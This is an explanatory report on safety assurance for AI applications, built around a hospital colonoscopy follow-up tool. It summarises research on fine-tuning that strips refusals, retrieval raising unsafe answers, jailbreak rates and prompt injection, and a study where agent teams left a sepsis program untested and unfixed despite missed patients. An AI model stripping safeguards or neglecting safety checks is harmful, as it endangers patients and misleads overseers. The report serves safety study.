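# Safety Assurance for AI Applications in Specific Uses

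## AI models, AI applications and who builds, sells and uses them

An AI application is a whole product in use. It includes an AI model, the instructions, data sources, software tools, filters and user interface around it, and the people who work with it. The model is the trained part that turns an input into an output. A bank's help chat and a program that drafts a doctor's letters are both applications. Safety assurance for an application means producing evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated claim about it, usually that it is safe enough for one job in one setting.

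Many current applications contain a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text that takes a piece of writing (the prompt) and generates a likely continuation. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) points out that one organisation typically trains such a model and others then adapt it to many purposes, so the same model can be part of both a spell-checker and a diagnostic aid. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* on a pilot that matched 17 organisations using AI applications with specialist testing firms. According to the report, the product around the model matters because a clinic tolerates fewer errors than a customer service desk does, and because each data source or older system that a product connects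 to the model can also fail.

### One patient's reports, step by step

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. A laboratory then examines the tissue and writes a histopathology report. Someone has to combine the colonoscopy and histopathology reports to decide when the patient should come back. Published guidelines set the interval mainly by the number, size and type of polyps.

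AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes an application that Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, built for this task. The tool takes in both reports, extracts eight key facts and recommends a follow-up interval under the guidelines of the US Multi-Society Task Force, a joint body of American specialist societies. Two related systems have parts that Changi's tool lacks. The first is a research system that Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues developed at a London hospital trust (*Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis*, 2026). The second went into live use in Boston, where Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues used it to move the follow-up dates of 118,181 patients from an old record system to a new one (*Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow*, 2026). The Boston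 system copied dates that doctors had already written down and made no recommendations of its own.

For example, a patient's doctor might remove three adenomas, a common type of polyp that can become cancerous. Each is under 10 millimetres across and shows only low-grade changes in its cells.

The application first takes in the text. At Changi, the text goes into the interface of PAIR, a platform that the government team Open Government Products developed. In Boston, the procedure reports were scans, so a text-recognition program had to convert them before the model could process them. An application can also have an input filter at this stage. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) describes this as a screen that catches problematic or sensitive content before it reaches the model, for example by removing personal details. Such a filter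 is a safeguard, the general term for anything added around a model to prevent or limit harm.

The model receives the reports along with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the application's builder writes in advance. Changi's prompt instructs the model to find facts such as the number and size of the polyps and the laboratory's diagnosis, then write a structured summary with a recommendation that follows the American guidelines.

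Some applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches relevant passages from a database or document store and the model uses them to write its answer. Changi's tool does not use retrieval, because it mainly summarises the reports it is given. A version that looked up the current guideline or the patient's earlier colonoscopies would need retrieval, and would then depend on the search finding the right pages.

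The model comes next. Changi uses a fine-tuned version of Claude, which the American company Anthropic develops. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples suited to the task. For this patient, the model should extract three adenomas with low-grade changes, the largest under 10 millimetres. It then goes straight on to write the recommendation.

In the London system, the model only extracts facts. Ordinary program code, which always gives the same output for the same input, then applies the British guidelines to them. The code raises an alert if there is cancer, discards specimens that are not polyps, and adds up the rest. It classes a patient as high-risk if they have at least two premalignant polyps, one or more of them advanced (large, or with more serious cell changes), or at least five premalignant polyps of any kind. Three small low-grade adenomas meet neither condition,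 so the code returns "no surveillance". Zecevic and colleagues chose this split so that clinicians could inspect the extracted facts and the rules separately, and the hospital could update the rules when the guidelines change without changing the model. Changi's live tool has no such code. Its testers, the consulting company SoftServe, wrote the American rules as a program, but only to check the tool's answers.

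The same patient would get a different answer in Singapore. Tao and Yao (2026) compared four sets of guidelines in *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance*. For three or four small adenomas of this kind, the American guidelines recommend another colonoscopy in three to five years and the Asia-Pacific guidelines recommend one in three years. The British guidelines recommend no surveillance colonoscopy and leave the patient to the national screening programme. An output of "no surveillance" would therefore be correct in London but wrong in Singapore, even if the model had extracted every fact correctly. This is why assurance starts from the context of use, which consists of the application's intended task, users, affected people, setting and limits.

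An output filter can check the recommendation before it reaches anyone. The Boston team looked for follow-up intervals shorter than six months or longer than ten years. Very long intervals usually meant that the model had mistaken the calendar year of the next examination for the number of years to wait. In an earlier trial, the model had turned an instruction to return at age 45 into an interval of 45 years. Simple limits catch mistakes like these but miss wrong answers that look ordinary, such as five years where the doctor wrote three.

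The interface is also part of the application. Changi's tool presents a formatted paragraph with the eight facts and the recommendation. In Boston, the interval appeared in the patient's record with a note to the clinician that gave the source document and its date and included the words "please confirm". The wording and placement of such a note affect whether anyone checks the source document.

The clinician who acts on the result comes last, and often knows things that the two reports leave out. A gastroenterologist in London reviewed full patient records and found that 32 of 127 consecutive cases belonged on a different care pathway, for instance because of inflammatory bowel disease. This was one doctor's review at one hospital, and the proportion could well differ elsewhere, but any tool that takes in only the two reports will lack the rest of the patient's history. That limitation is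 hard to reconcile with Changi's plans. Its pilot was meant to lead to large-scale deployment without manual checking, but AI Verify Foundation concluded from the same pilot that an expert has to stay involved to deal with unusual cases.

An AI agent is an application in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, often over many steps. None of these three systems is an agent, but Changi's tool would become one if it also searched the clinic's calendar and booked the appointment. For agents, IMDA suggests that an output filter also check whether each action is safe and valid before the software executes it.

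A hazard is a situation an AI application can bring about that could lead to harm, such as a recommendation of "no surveillance" for someone who needs a colonoscopy in three years. The harm, a cancer found late, might follow years afterwards or never. Safety engineers have long distinguished between hazards and harm. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a syringe pump set to the wrong dosage rate and stress that hazards depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs limits on its force. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance workers, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

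### Who can see and change what

AI applications commonly involve three roles. The model developer trains the model. The vendor sells the application and may also have trained its model. The deployer uses the application in its own work. For Changi's tool, Anthropic is the model developer and the hospital is the deployer. There is no vendor in the ordinary sense, because the hospital wrote the prompt itself and ran it on a government platform.

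Organisations usually get an AI application by building it on a model rented from a developer, buying a finished product, or switching on an AI feature in software they already own. Control over the application's parts typically divides as follows, although a contract can change this.

| Arrangement | Model | Instructions, data sources and rules | Filters and interface | What the deployer can see |
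|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build on a rented model | The developer trains it and decides which versions to offer; the deployer picks one | The deployer writes and changes them | The deployer builds them; the developer may run filters of its own | Everything except the inside of the model and the developer's own filters |
| Buy a finished product | The vendor picks it, often from another company | The vendor writes them; the deployer may add documents or adjust settings | The vendor builds them | Inputs, outputs and whatever the vendor discloses |
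| Switch on a feature in software already owned | The software company picks it | The software company writes them; the deployer may get a few settings | The software company builds them into existing screens | Inputs, outputs and general product documents |

The Boston project shows what the builder of an application can and cannot change. When the model confused an age with an interval, the team rewrote the prompt, moved from GPT-4 to the newer GPT-4 Turbo, and reran the earlier cases to make sure nothing else had got worse. The team needed nobody's permission to do this, but it could not have repaired the model itself, which belongs to OpenAI.

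A hospital has less of that freedom when it uses a model through a platform. Changi's staff could edit their prompt, and did so for the tests, but the platform, PAIR, did not support adding automatic checks or rule-based code to the live tool. AI Verify Foundation describes the choice as one between substantial integration work and making users go through several prompts for each patient.

Builders can also run or train a model themselves. The London team used Phi-4, whose weights Microsoft publishes. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The team ran one fixed revision on the hospital's own servers, so Microsoft could not alter or withdraw it, but the hospital had to supply and maintain the hardware. In *Distilling Knowledge in Gastroenterology*, Mau, Garg and colleagues (2026) at the Mayo Clinic and the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire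 trained their own small model on 5,500 colonoscopy reports and 7,000 pathology reports. A clinic that trains a model and then uses it is both model developer and deployer.

Other AI applications come as features of existing software. TechTarget's *Survey* covers a study of 2,174 US hospitals, 31.5% of which were early adopters in 2024 of generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) integrated with their electronic record systems. These hospitals may never have bought the AI separately, which is when someone would normally ask for test results, so they may never have been prompted to ask.

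### Three questions about safety

People who ask whether an AI product is safe may want to know whether the model is safe, whether the application is safe in a particular use, or whether the organisation responsible is well managed. Each question needs different evidence, and a good answer to one does not settle the others. Mökander and colleagues proposed a separate kind of audit (a systematic and independent examination of evidence) for each.

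Their model audit takes place after a model's initial training and before its release, and is not tied to any single use. It covers things like how well the model performs across many tasks, how it handles unexpected input, how easily someone could extract private training data from it, and how truthful it is. The auditors need the same technical access as the developer. Mökander and colleagues caution that a high score on a general test of truthfulness does not imply that the model will be truthful in a specialised field. So however well Claude does in such an audit, Changi still has to check whether its tool counts polyps correctly in its own doctors' reports. How much of an application's safety can come from the model is disputed.

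An application audit first checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the model developer intends. It then examines how the product affects people, before and after release. For Changi's tool, this means checking whether the extracted facts match the reports, whether the recommendations match the guideline, and what happens to patients when they don't.

The governance audit examines the organisation. Mökander and colleagues had in mind the companies that design and distribute language models, but a governance audit can also examine a vendor or a hospital. It could check, for example, who may change the prompt and who hears about it when a recommendation turns out to be wrong. Certificates for management systems cover this kind of question, but a hospital could hold one and still run a tool that applies the wrong country's guideline.

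Mökander and colleagues think an assessor can typically judge an application from its inputs, outputs and public documents. McDermid and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, hold that assessing a system in its context requires seeing its design. How much an assessor needs to see depends largely on what they want to find out. They can compare an application's recommendations with those of experts using only inputs and outputs, but they need more to trace a wrong recommendation to its cause. SoftServe wanted to check each of the eight facts separately, but Changi's tool delivered them in a paragraph of prose. The hospital changed the tool's prompt to produce labelled fields that a program could compare one by one. If the hospital had bought the tool as a finished product, it would have had to ask the vendor to make this change.

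## Why a safe model does not guarantee a safe application

Model developers spend heavily on testing their models and training them to refuse dangerous requests. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that this work has limits because, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether an AI system is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

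### The argument from missing context

The argument starts from outputs that are harmless when one person uses them and harmful when another does. A phishing email, for example, tries to trick someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. Its text may mention only an urgent deadline and a link to click, as many honest emails do, while the malicious part is the page behind the link.

The model also lacks the information to tell a phishing email from a marketing email, because an attacker can ask for the text without showing the model the page the email will link to. To be sure of never helping an attacker, the model would have to refuse to write any emails, including ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people cannot delegate such decisions to the model, and that the main defences belong where the attack arrives. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of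 known malicious addresses.

They find the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model could rule out helping only by refusing all bioengineering requests. Someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

All of these are cases of misuse, the essay's main subject. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies, though less strongly, to many accidents, biased outputs and other failures, but they do not work it out for those. Unlike an attacker, Changi General Hospital wants its colonoscopy tool's model to have the context, and can state in the prompt that the American guidelines apply. A builder can therefore supply much of what an attacker would withhold, but not all of it, since the two reports may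 leave out a patient's inflammatory bowel disease. The other half of the argument still applies in full. "No surveillance" is right for a patient in London and wrong for the same patient in Singapore, and a reader cannot tell from the words alone whether the answer is right.

### Where a fix to the model works

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that developers can sometimes improve safety by intervening directly on the model, while other measures belong in the surrounding system or the setting. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted part of this. Some content, most clearly sexual images of children, is harmful in any context, so a model can refuse to produce it without knowing the context. Narayanan and Kapoor put long passages of memorised copyrighted text in the same group.

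The builder of an image application would struggle to check by ordinary testing whether a model can generate sexual images of children. Engineers usually look for harmful capabilities by prompting a model and inspecting its output, but US law forbids generating these images for any purpose, including testing, as Zewe explains in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. Someone has to examine the model by other means. According to Zewe, reports of such AI-generated material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than 1.5 million in 2025.

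Narayanan and Kapoor's essay first listed intimate images made without a person's consent as another exception to their rule, until a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person consented. The corrected essay says that this case fits the rule, but that refusing all nude images is still a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing all emails is hard to justify. So a model-level fix can work even without context, provided that a blanket refusal places little burden on legitimate users.

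Making the model itself safer also helps when nobody controls the application around it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a 2026 newsletter from a company working with Anthropic, describes training a model so that dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, is stored in separate compartments that the developer can remove. However, if an application includes a search tool that supplies the missing knowledge, the model can still use it.

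O'Keefe's point therefore holds for content that is dangerous in itself and for models that people will run without safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's point holds for outputs whose harm depends on their use, which covers most of what a hospital or a bank wants from an AI application. A hospital can reasonably expect the model developer to make the model refuse requests for bomb instructions, but not to have checked the hospital's follow-up intervals.

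### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues trace a similar divide to two engineering traditions. The older one, which they call downstream safety, began around 1950 with space flight and military technology. Its engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it and work out which faults could combine to produce a hazard. They call most of the current work on general-purpose models upstream safety. Developers measure what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and add controls before anyone has chosen a particular use.

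The humanoid robot example shows why upstream work cannot replace the rest of the safety work. Testing the robot by itself would not tell an engineer which controls matter most, because a care home and a factory need different ones. Participants at a US research workshop agreed on the general point, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. Scale also matters, because a fault shared by a whole fleet of self-driving cars endangers more people than one bad driver does.

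Test scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how the model will be used. Downstream engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer. In upstream tests, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) can succeed in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues remark that this rate looks very far from acceptable, but that whether it is acceptable depends on the use.

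An application can also cause harm without any part failing. Traditional safety analysis looked for faults and assumed that a system working as designed was safe. Self-driving cars made that assumption hard to keep, and engineers now also ask whether the intended function is safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the same idea to AI. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, including people, and benchmark scores as measurements of one component. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that met technical standards but ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. The example is less clear-cut than Terren suggests, because the model was at fault as well as the employer's lack of oversight. The model had learned the bias from past hiring decisions, and a better test of it might have caught the problem.

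Engineers can analyse a part before they know how it will be used. Some standards, including the car industry's ISO 26262, call such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice, because the supplier has to consider every way a customer might use the part. Their example is a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. A motor that cuts out could presumably pull the car sideways in some of these layouts and merely slow it in others. A carmaker has to analyse only the layout it has chosen.

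McDermid and colleagues see a resemblance between this kind of analysis and the tests that developers run on general-purpose models. But the analysis is harder for a language model, because the motor has four layouts and nobody can list all of a language model's uses. A developer could usefully tell deployers how the model tends to fail, and each deployer would then work out what those failures mean in its own setting. For example, a model often does worse on inputs unlike its training data, so the maker of a self-driving car would have to ask whether French and German road signs differ in ways that could cause a crash. McDermid and colleagues think the methods for linking a model's failures to their consequences in a particular setting still need research.

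### Adding retrieval

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompts, retrieval, tool interfaces and users' ways of working among the things that shape a model's behaviour. Researchers can test whether these factors matter by changing them while keeping the model fixed. One experiment does this fairly directly for retrieval.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered once from the question alone and once with five paragraphs that a search program had retrieved from English Wikipedia, along with an instruction to use only those paragraphs. A separate language model rated each answer as safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the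 number of risk categories in which they occurred rose from seven to all sixteen.

Harmful content in the documents explains only a little of this. About 95% of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer to the question, and more than four-fifths of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came from those sets. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
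|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

When An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers, they found that models had used harmless documents to produce harmful answers. One model used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. Models also added their own knowledge, despite being instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources, but they did not test this.

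Gemma-7B looked like a safe exception to the trend partly because it was bad at answering questions. When the questions were harmless and the paragraphs did contain the answers, it refused 22% of the time and got only 42.5% right, while the other models got 64% to 78% right.

Testing the model alone could also make some risks look greater than they are in the application. Attack prompts that An and colleagues had optimised against Llama-3-8B alone mostly failed once retrieval was added. Someone who tested only the model would have overestimated those attacks and missed the unsafe answers to plain questions.

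The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may hold up better. The study also applied one definition of "unsafe" to every use, which included tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law. An and colleagues acknowledge that it may be appropriate for a tool that searches legal statutes to answer legal questions. They measured how attaching a search engine changes a model's refusals, and how much harm follows from that change depends on the product.

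### Dividing the work among agents

Some applications split a job among several agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams did better on business goals but were worse at following rules of behaviour. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) then looked for the cause.

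In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them. Some agents worked alone. Others worked in a team, in which a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, all running on the same model.

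With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles while keeping out misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer that has tested a single agent therefore knows little about how a team built from the same model will behave, and a team that does well on one task may not do well on another.

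According to an LLM judge that reviewed transcripts of the sepsis runs, the teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program on real data or to notice that it would miss sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychological studies of bystanders in emergencies. In their statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The link was weaker on the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

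Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's part of it. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of the single agents. The model stayed the same throughout, so the way people had organised the agents caused both the loss of safety and its recovery.

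The effect may be larger or smaller in other products, because Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models and chose software tasks on which earlier work had already found a gap. A lower safety score also partly reflected a different trade-off between missed cases and cost, which the instructions had left open. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard, but a hospital would have to decide for itself how many missed cases it could accept.

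### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a less clear example because it changes the model itself. But a vendor or deployer often fine-tunes the model after the developer has finished safety testing, so the application uses a version that the developer did not test.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. This second finding matters more to well-meaning developers, and later work has examined it in more detail.

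In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models, using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. The worst version complied with 91.7%, up from 24.3% in the original model. Training on collections of general instructions and answers usually weakened refusals, while training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly did not. Changing only the random seed could shift the result by as much as 26 points.

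For each original model, Cao and colleagues also built a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned versions. Just before the answer began, the separation was smaller than in the original models, and it had shrunk most where refusals had weakened most. The fine-tuned models evidently still contain information about the harm, although a probe cannot show whether they use it.

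*RefusalGuard* (2026) casts doubt on the reassuring result for mathematics data. It reports that two models lost much of their safety after fine-tuning on the same collection of problems. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, kept refusing in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the training or in the safety tests may explain the conflict. *RefusalGuard* also presents a training method that preserved refusals much better, but a builder who rents a model may have no control over how the developer's fine-tuning service works. The practical course is to measure refusals again after every round of fine-tuning.

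Changi's tool uses a fine-tuned Claude, so fine-tuning may have weakened its refusals too, although Cao and colleagues studied only models with published weights and up to 32 billion parameters. Weaker refusals would probably matter little in a tool that reads colonoscopy reports for hospital staff, but they could be a serious problem if the same model were used in a public chat service.

### What a weak model rules out

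A good application design cannot make up for every fault in the model. An and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order of safety with and without retrieval, and concluded that the model that is safest alone will probably also be safest when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety barely changed when the documents were safe. Zephyr, whose makers had removed its safety training, gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the questions both with and without retrieval.

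Factual errors pass through the rest of a product in much the same way. The code in the London colonoscopy system classes five small premalignant polyps as high-risk. If the model finds only four of the five, the code will apply the rule correctly, but to the wrong number, and return "no surveillance". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that studying models makes sense where people rely on them for advice, and cite an investigation in which most models often answered questions about elections incorrectly.

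Builders can safely let a model do less if it is easy to manipulate. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping the model will follow them as though they came from the user. If these attacks often succeed, the builder can prevent the model from reading outside text, or from sending messages and making payments, but either restriction may remove the reason for using an agent.

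Builders can add a second check, but it may share the model's weaknesses. Engineers call it a common mode failure when several parts fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues say this could happen when safeguards adapt the same underlying model through fine-tuning or retrieval. They also say that two different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. If one copy of a model overlooks a polyp because the pathologist used an unusual abbreviation, a second copy checking its work may well overlook it too.

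## Deciding what safe means for one use

Any tool that reads colonoscopy reports will sometimes miss a polyp. Before testing one, a hospital has to decide what miss rate it can accept, which depends on what a miss does to the patient and how often doctors make the same mistake. The team usually starts by defining the context of use and identifying the people at risk. It then looks for hazards, rates them and decides how much risk is tolerable. Finally, before testing begins, it turns each hazard into an acceptance criterion, a measurable condition that the application must meet.

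### The context of use and the people at risk

Changi General Hospital might describe its tool's job as drafting a follow-up interval under the American guidelines for an adult whose doctor has examined the whole bowel and removed every polyp. A gastroenterologist would confirm the draft. The hospital also has to say which patients the tool should not be used for. *Adherence to 2020 US Multi-Society Task Force Guidelines for Post-Polypectomy Surveillance* (Idouchi, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) studied follow-up at two American teaching hospitals and excluded patients over 75 and those with a poorly cleaned bowel, inflammatory bowel disease, an inherited cancer syndrome, or a personal or family history of bowel cancer. Changi could start from much the same list, since the standard intervals may not suit these patients.

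Somebody has to check the written exclusions before using a tool, or the exclusions themselves become a hazard. The London tool, for example, recommended an interval even for patients who belonged on another care pathway.

The tool most obviously puts the patient at risk, but it can also harm other people. A needless colonoscopy takes a slot from someone on the waiting list, and mixing up two records can harm both patients. Changi's priorities, as reported in AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), covered inaccurate summaries, departures from the guidelines and the hospital's legal exposure, but not the waiting list.

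### Finding the hazards

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method from the chemical industry. A team uses short guide words to imagine what could go wrong with each flow in a plant, such as the liquid in one pipe: no flow, more flow, less flow, or the wrong substance. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses a version called SHARD, which applies the method to information flowing between the parts of a computer system. For each deviation, the team records possible causes, effects, existing means of detection and protection, and a design recommendation.

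One such flow in Changi's tool is the number of adenomas, which passes from the reports into the recommendation. "No" would mean that the summary gives no count. "More" could mean that one polyp is counted twice because both reports describe it. "Less" could mean that the summary counts two adenomas when the patient had three, and "other than" could mean that the count comes from another patient's report.

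*EHAZOP* (2024), which looks for ethical hazards in an assistive robot, turns the guide words into questions about the user's expectations. One is what would happen if the robot did something earlier than the user expects. For the colonoscopy tool, this could mean making a recommendation before the laboratory has reported. Zecevic and colleagues note that hospitals already often depart from the guidelines because nobody updates the interval when the pathology result arrives. The guide words are only prompts, though, and a team with little imagination or no clinician will get little from them.

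*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) calls failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) a "bottom-up" method. The team takes each component, asks how it could fail and traces the effect on the whole system. Suppose the interface cuts off the end of a long pathology report, so the last specimen never reaches the model. The model then counts two small adenomas instead of three, and the follow-up interval under American guidelines lengthens from 3–5 years to 7–10 years. FMEA suits chains like this one, but it usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss harm that occurs only when two failures combine.

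A fault tree works in the other direction, starting from a single hazard, such as a patient leaving with an interval that is too long, and tracing back to its possible causes. An AND joins causes that must all occur, and an OR joins causes when any one is enough. Here the draft must be wrong AND the clinician must fail to correct it. The draft could be wrong because the model miscounted the polyps OR misread a size OR applied the wrong rule. If engineers know the probabilities, they can multiply them across an AND when the causes are independent, and approximate the total across an OR by adding them when the causes are rare.

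These methods mostly look for departures from the design, so the team also has to consider the safety of the intended function, meaning harm the application could do while working as designed. For example, *Natural Language Processing for Assessing Quality Indicators* compares doctors by how often they find adenomas. Doctors who found them in more than 45% of colonoscopies recommended waiting ten years before the next colonoscopy for 46.1% of patients, while those who found them in fewer than 30% recommended it for 77.8%. The second group had probably missed polyps, although differences between the patients might explain part of the gap. A tool that reads the second group's reports perfectly will still recommend intervals that are too long, and comparing its output with the reports would not reveal the problem.

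### Cutting the list down

General catalogues of AI risks can run to hundreds of entries, and no project can test for all of them. A project can shorten the list by starting from a published framework and removing the risks that do not apply. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did this for its chatbots. It gives the example of an aircraft parts maker, which may care little about hateful content and a great deal about wrong technical details, while the priorities for a companion chatbot are the reverse. The paper also advises against splitting a risk into finer categories unless they call for different remedies.

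GovTech chose three groups of risk: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. It included political content because the civil service has to stay politically neutral. It divided specialised advice into fields such as law, finance and medicine so that a team building a chatbot to teach biology, for example, could drop the medical tests. Goh and colleagues recommend checking the list with legal, product, technical and compliance staff, but do not mention asking the public.

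*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) adapts system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other safety-critical fields. A team using the method first lists everyone with a stake in the application and what each of them values, then turns those values into possible losses. Next, it identifies hazards, the system states that could lead to each loss, and rewrites each hazard as a condition the system must satisfy. In later steps, the team examines the safeguards by asking what happens if someone acts too late, in the wrong order or not at all.

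Hong and colleagues tried this on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using GPT-4o to draft the lists. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. One hazard the researchers say they would not otherwise have anticipated was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

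Fifty hazards are still a lot, and Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three, which did not include the dangerous trails. Some of the 50, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are more like missing features than situations that could lead to harm. A language model suggested what hikers and local businesses care about, and nobody seems to have asked the hikers or businesses themselves.

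*Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) combines the two approaches. A language model reviews a fixed list of risks, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, from each stakeholder's point of view, using several wordings of the prompt. A risk stays on that stakeholder's list only if the model picks it every time. This removes unstable answers, but a model can still be consistently wrong about what patients fear.

In the Singapore pilot that included Changi, each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) shows that inaccurate or incomplete output was the most common concern, raised for at least 15 of the 17 applications. The organisers' follow-up programme, AI Verify Foundation and IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), now suggests four standard risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. It also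 lists concerns that depend on the use, including health, unfair treatment and human oversight.

Using the four standard risks, Changi would identify invented polyps and leaked records as dangers, but it would probably miss the waiting list, which comes up quickly when someone asks what each person stands to lose. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) likewise argues that the use should determine which listed risks are relevant. It makes sense to start from the people affected and then use the framework to check for omissions, especially if the team includes some of those people.

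### Rating the risks: Australia's trial

The US standards agency NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. *SAFARI* (2026) explains that carmakers using ISO 26262 assess how often a dangerous situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how far the people involved could still control the situation. Assessing control is useful for AI applications too. A gastroenterologist with the pathology report open can catch a wrong count, but a patient who receives a letter saying "no surveillance" has almost no way to tell that it is wrong.

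Likelihood is hard to rate before anyone has tested the application, so the team has to use figures from similar systems. The London tool got the number of specimens wrong for 4% to 7% of tissue containers, depending on which report it read. Changi uses a different model and different reports, so this error rate could serve only as a first guess.

From September to November 2024, Australia's government tested a draft impact assessment tool for rating AI risks. Staff from 21 agencies volunteered to use it on their own projects, and the Digital Transformation Agency, which ran the trial, described the results in *Findings and recommendations*. In the first three of the tool's 11 sections, an official described the use and its benefits and rated its main risks. If every rating was low, a senior executive could approve the use at that point. If any rating was medium or high, the assessment continued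 through the remaining eight sections.

The agencies reported 43 assessments and returned 23 survey responses, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. In nearly two-thirds of the responses, agencies said the tool had helped identify risks that existing processes would have missed, and in about 40% they said it had led to changes in the project. Filling in the form took five working days or less in nearly 90% of cases, although one assessment involved more than 20 people and took more than 20 days.

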